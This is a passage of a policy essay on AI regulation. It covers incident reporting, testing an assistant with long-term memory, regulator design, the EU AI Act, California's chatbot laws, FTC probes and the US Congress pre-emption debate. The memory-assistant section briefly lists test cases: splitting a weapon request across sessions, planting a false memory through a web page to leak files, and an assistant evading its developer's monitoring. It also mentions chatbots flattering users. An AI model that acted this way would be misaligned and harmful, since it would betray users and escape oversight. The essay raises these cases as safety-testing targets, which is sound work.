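A company that sells one program to hospitals can meet this duty easily, but it is much harder for the developer of a general assistant that people use for thousands of purposes. A sensible rule would make the developer analyse a short list of common uses with serious consequences, such as medical advice, and make a hospital or welfare office analyse its own uses. François and colleagues add that developers lack standard safety tools, which raises their costs, and that there are too few tests in languages other than English.

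Monitoring after release is easiest for a company that runs its own chatbot. The developer of an open model can't see what people do with their copies, so the duty to monitor would have to fall on whoever builds a product from it. That duty wouldn't apply to someone who runs the model at home.

The main change to incident reporting would be to make companies report a rise in the rate of a type of incident, even if no single case looked serious enough to report. Suppose an assistant's developer normally receives four complaints a month that it talked somebody out of taking prescribed medicine, and then receives 12. If complaints arrive independently at the usual rate, the chance of 12 or more in a month is about one in 1,100, so the rise is a good reason to investigate.

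The number of false alarms depends heavily on the threshold for reporting. If a company tracked 100 kinds of complaint, each averaging four a month, one of them would jump to 12 by chance about once every 11 months. If the rule required a report whenever complaints doubled to eight, there would be about five false alarms a month. The company would also have to allow for news coverage and for growth in its number of users, but unlike the compilers of a public incident database, it knows how many users it has.

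Aviation's near-miss system works partly because, in the United States, reports go to NASA rather than the regulator, so pilots can admit a mistake without sending it straight to the people who might punish them. AI companies have another reason to keep quiet, because people are suing them over events like the ones they would report. A government could keep reports of near misses confidential and publish reports of actual harm, with users' names removed. Otherwise, confidentiality meant to help developers learn could also keep evidence from the families of people who were hurt.

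### An assistant with long-term memory

Suppose a company is about to sell an assistant with long-term memory to 20 million people. The assistant keeps notes on each user and uses those notes in later conversations. If a user mentions in March that she quarreled with her sister, the assistant may bring up the quarrel in June.

A narrow assessment would already have several things to test:

- Can someone get help with a weapon by spreading the request over many sessions, so that no single session looks dangerous?
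- Can an attacker plant a false memory through a web page, and make the assistant leak the user's files weeks later?
- Can the assistant use its notes to get around its developer's monitoring?

A wide assessment would keep all of these and add tests of how ordinary use affects people. Some of the added tests need very little private data.

| What a wide assessment would add | Data needed | Privacy problem |
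|---|---|---|
| Does it reveal one person's secrets to someone who shares the device? | Conversations with invented households | Almost none |
| Does its advice get worse once it remembers that a user is disabled? | Pairs of test accounts that differ in one remembered fact | Almost none before release; a check on real users needs their disability status |
| Does it confirm a mistaken belief more strongly as its memory grows? | Simulated users first, then real conversations over months | Somebody or some software examines a long, intimate history |
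| Do users see less of their friends? | Repeated surveys | The company or its researchers learn about life outside the product |
| Do more users have a mental health crisis? | A link between use of the assistant and medical records | Two very sensitive sets of records come together |

The company could do the first two tests in days. It could also have another AI play a user for a simulated year to see whether the assistant becomes more flattering as its notes build up. The same simulation could test whether someone can get help with a weapon by spreading the request over many sessions, so the narrow and wide assessments could share some of the equipment. But the simulation wouldn't show what happens to real users, because a simulated user can't become lonely.

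Studies of rare harm in real people have to be large. Suppose 1% of similar people would have a mental health crisis over six months without the memory feature, and the feature raises this to 1.2%. Among 20 million customers, that is 40,000 more people in crisis. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 43,000 people with the feature and 43,000 without it. At $100 to recruit and survey each person, the trial would cost $8.6 million. The largest AI companies could afford that, but many start-ups couldn't. The trial would also take six months, and a new model may replace the old one before the results arrive.

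A staggered release would be cheaper. The company could first run the quick tests and a study of a few hundred people. It could then turn on memory for a random group of customers who volunteered, and compare them with volunteers still waiting for it. This would expose some people to a harm that nobody had ruled out, but an ordinary launch would expose all 20 million customers to it without a comparison group.

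The privacy problems are harder to solve with money. A person who deletes something from an assistant's memory expects it to be gone, but an investigator may need to know what the assistant remembered when it gave bad advice. The records would also include people who never agreed to be in them, such as the sister. If users know that someone is watching for signs of distress, they may stop confiding in the assistant, even if it was helping them.

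Software could scan the conversations on the company's own computers and send researchers only totals. It might also withhold any total below ten to avoid identifying anyone, but that could hide rare harms. Software also finds mainly what someone has set it to look for. Asking volunteers to share their full histories would help researchers find other harms, although people who are unwell or ashamed may be less likely to volunteer.

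On these numbers, the quick tests and the monitoring seem clearly worth requiring for a product with 20 million users. The link to medical records is harder to justify as a routine requirement. A regulator could reserve it for cases where the tests or monitoring had already found a problem.

### Who should do the work

One body could handle everything from viruses to welfare claims. Its staff would see when one flaw in a model's training caused several kinds of harm, and companies would deal with a single office. But the same people would need to understand weapons, psychiatry and benefits law. If a wide assessment of one product took five specialists six months, assessing 20 products a year would take 50 full-time staff, about half the recent number of technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute. Ministers would have to pay for those people or accept less work on security.

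Separate bodies could each have their own experts and legal powers. A health regulator would examine the memory assistant's medical advice, a privacy regulator would examine its notes, and a security institute would test for weapons and hacking risks. Even if each did its part well, nobody would be responsible for the user who becomes isolated unless a government assigned that job.

The compromise is a security institute that passes its findings to the regulators of particular sectors. It would test a model once and, for example, tell the financial regulator if the model gave men and women different advice. This would reduce duplicated work, but three things would have to change. The institute would need companies' permission, or a law, to share confidential information. Regulators would have to reply and explain what they had done. Most importantly, the institute would have to test for problems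 such as bias in order to have findings about them to share.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri's November 2026 proposals for the British institute could add testing capacity. The institute would help set requirements for independent testing firms, and the national accreditation service could certify the firms that met them, giving government buyers a list of approved testers. The proposals mostly concern security and critical infrastructure, but a health service could use the same arrangement to require months-long tests of a chatbot before buying it. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, would make it cheaper for new firms to start.

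Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff and say it shouldn't become a research funder. That advice would complicate the third design, because the institute already pays outside researchers to study emotional dependence on companion apps. If it stopped, the work might end unless another public body took over the grants. Private testers pose a different problem, because the companies they examine may also be paying them.

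### Europe, California and the consumer regulator

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering both kinds of harm in one law. It bans some practices, including manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. It regulates the most capable general-purpose models and sets separate duties for high-risk uses such as deciding who gets public benefits. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents.

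These parts of the law take effect at different times. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025, though the European Commission can enforce those duties only from August 2026. The duties on high-risk uses were also due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Under that proposal, the EU would start enforcing its rules on systemic risks from frontier models more than a year before it applied its main rules on wrongful automated decisions.

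The memory assistant would also fit awkwardly into the Act. Being used by lonely people doesn't by itself make it a high-risk system. The ban on manipulation could apply in a severe case, and the developer of the underlying model might have to consider public health as a systemic risk. But neither provision clearly requires a company to track the assistant's effects on ordinary users for six months.

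California covers catastrophic risk and companion chatbots in separate laws, SB 53 and SB 243. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, two weeks after SB 53. It applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions such as customer service bots. Long-term memory would make a general assistant more likely to qualify. The operator of a covered system must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, such as referring them to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a child, then at least every three hours it must remind them to take a break and tell them that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue.

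From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. This is a step towards reporting patterns, though a rise might only mean that the chatbot has become better at detecting suicidal users. The law doesn't require long-term tests before release. Still, keeping the two laws separate makes them easier to amend, and together they cover more than SB 53 alone, though neither covers benefits software.

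CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills with the EU's approach up to June 2026. It finds that the strictest state proposals on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. This suggests that a state could more easily require a crisis procedure that many companies already have than a six-month trial that few run.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has instead used consumer protection law that predates chatbots. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of it. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design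 of its models.

Consumer law has an advantage over frontier laws because, under the FTC's long-standing policy on unfair practices, a small harm to many people can count as a substantial injury. The agency therefore doesn't need 50 victims or a single incident. It must show either that a company deceived people, or that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided the injury and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A chatbot that secretly flattered its users could plausibly meet one of these tests. But the FTC usually acts after a product is on sale, and an investigation isn't a finding that anyone broke the law. Its priorities can also change when its leaders do, so it would be risky to rely on the agency for routine testing.

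### The bargaining in Congress

American companies prefer one national rulebook to a different law in every state. In 2025 they nearly got Congress to block state AI laws without putting much in their place. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

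After that defeat, supporters of pre-emption had to offer something in return. What they mostly offered in 2026 was regulation of catastrophic risk.

In June a group of representatives led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, large frontier developers would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and hire licensed independent auditors. The federal testing centre, CAISI, would get up to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. In exchange, the draft would for three years override state laws that specifically target the *development* of AI models. It would not override laws about the use or deployment of AI, or block ordinary lawsuits.

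Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office acknowledged in a document that the draft would override California's requirement for developers to summarise their training data, part of the state's law on watermarks, and the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called this a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He argued that existing state laws did far more for child safety and consumers. LawAI, a legal research group, thought Congress shouldn't pass the draft as written, but that a version with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would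 be an excellent first step.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, including the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes annual audits for large developers and continuous outside assessment for the very largest. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for 90 days at a time.

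The outside assessors would have to decide whether a developer had done enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Taken literally, this test would have them count every benefit of a chatbot, including comfort to lonely people, but leave out harms such as suicides and delusions. A wider test could keep the same assessors and have them count these harms too.

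The June draft also protected employees who reported violations, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the new bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report them. Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the new bill, called it "only the first step" in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) and said people needed more protection from the harm these models can cause.

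The Senate's talks had a similar focus. By September, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would put developers under a duty of care, a legal obligation to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block certain unsafe models, and companies could appeal to a federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the bill would override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which.

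A duty of care can cover more than catastrophes. The Office of Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* summarises a rival bill that would require developers to prevent and mitigate "foreseeable harm to users". A company that ignored evidence of its chatbot encouraging suicide could breach that duty, but would be much less likely to breach the one in the Senate talks.

The talks are also a small example of the two kinds of harm competing for time. Cruz had cancelled an earlier committee session on AI legislation to concentrate on child safety. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce their bill within a week. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had by then raised concerns in public. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold,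 2026) reported that it was unclear whether any bill would appear before the November elections.

Cantwell published her own framework on 7 October. One of its six principles covers protections for children, support for workers and human oversight of "consequential" AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). This makes the framework wider than the FRONTIER Act. But its strictest rules, which set mandatory standards and require an independent audit before release, are aimed at systems that could cause catastrophic harm, not at present-day harms. Londono (2026) objects in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework has to override state laws, because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing.

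### What pre-emption could trade away

The June draft separates deployment from development, so a state could still regulate what a chatbot does to its users while the federal government regulated how companies build frontier models. This would give consumers some protection, but companies often create everyday harms during development. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users came from how OpenAI trained it. A state could have required the finished chatbot to show a crisis hotline, but a law about the training itself would probably have counted as regulating development.

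The table applies three versions of pre-emption to California's two laws and to two invented ones. Most entries are judgements based on summaries of the bills, and a court reading the full text could decide differently.

| State rule | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act with a federal floor, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 on frontier models | Overridden for three years | Overridden | Survives where it protects people more |
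| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots | Probably survives: deployment | Probably survives: deployment, and partly protection of minors | Survives |
| Invented law: developers must not train chatbots on users' approval alone | Probably overridden: development | Probably survives: not about catastrophic risk | Survives |
| Invented law: developers must report patterns of harm to adult users | Arguable | Arguable: incident reporting | Probably survives |

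The last row matters most for the duties that a wider scope would require. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning "frontier AI catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and independent verification, or incident reporting". If "catastrophic-risk" applies to everything in that list, a state could still require reports about chatbots and depression, but if it applies only to transparency, the state might not be able to. The bill also preserves state rules on deployers, but OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so its lawyers could argue that a reporting duty fell on it as a developer.

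The trade could therefore happen without anyone voting to repeal a consumer law. Congress would get federal audits for catastrophic risk, companies would get one set of rules, and states would lose some of their power to add duties beyond those in the federal law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the June draft could override several state laws on developers, including the three frontier laws. A general ban on state AI laws, like the one the Senate rejected in 2025, would go much further and could also remove chatbot rules.

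Companies reasonably complain about having to follow many different state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. A start-up can't easily hire a lawyer for each state. The CCIA's chief economist estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers only the federal budget, so it leaves out what families lose when states can no longer protect them.

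### The coalition letter

On 16 September, while the senators were still negotiating, 20 organisations sent the Senate's leaders a letter, which ARI (2026) published. They included both groups known mainly for their work on catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute, and consumer groups such as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media. They asked that a law on frontier AI include at least binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that left states free to go further.

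The signatories mentioned "additional child chatbot safety requirements" only near the end, among other measures that deserved Congress's attention. This order is striking for a coalition with so many consumer groups. But the federal minimum they demanded would protect the states' power to regulate chatbots, so they could put frontier standards first in Washington without giving up their consumer agenda elsewhere. The order therefore doesn't necessarily mean that those groups care less about children. If pre-emption removed the states' power, the groups would give up much more by putting frontier standards first.

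They also cited present-day harm to argue for rules on catastrophic risk. They wrote that companies had repeatedly released "products that endanger users" and so couldn't be trusted to set their own safety rules. A company's record with ordinary products may help legislators judge whether to believe its promises about more dangerous ones.

Part of the House bargain has since moved in the coalition's direction. On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the bill does. By the end of November she hadn't published the full text. A floor would make it easier to widen the scope of AI safety state by state, but it would leave companies with much of the patchwork of state laws that pre-emption was supposed to remove. The trade group's president was due to speak on the subject in Washington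 on 1 December, and one question for the panel was whether the industry would accept a floor.

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections and will take over in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but doesn't expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.
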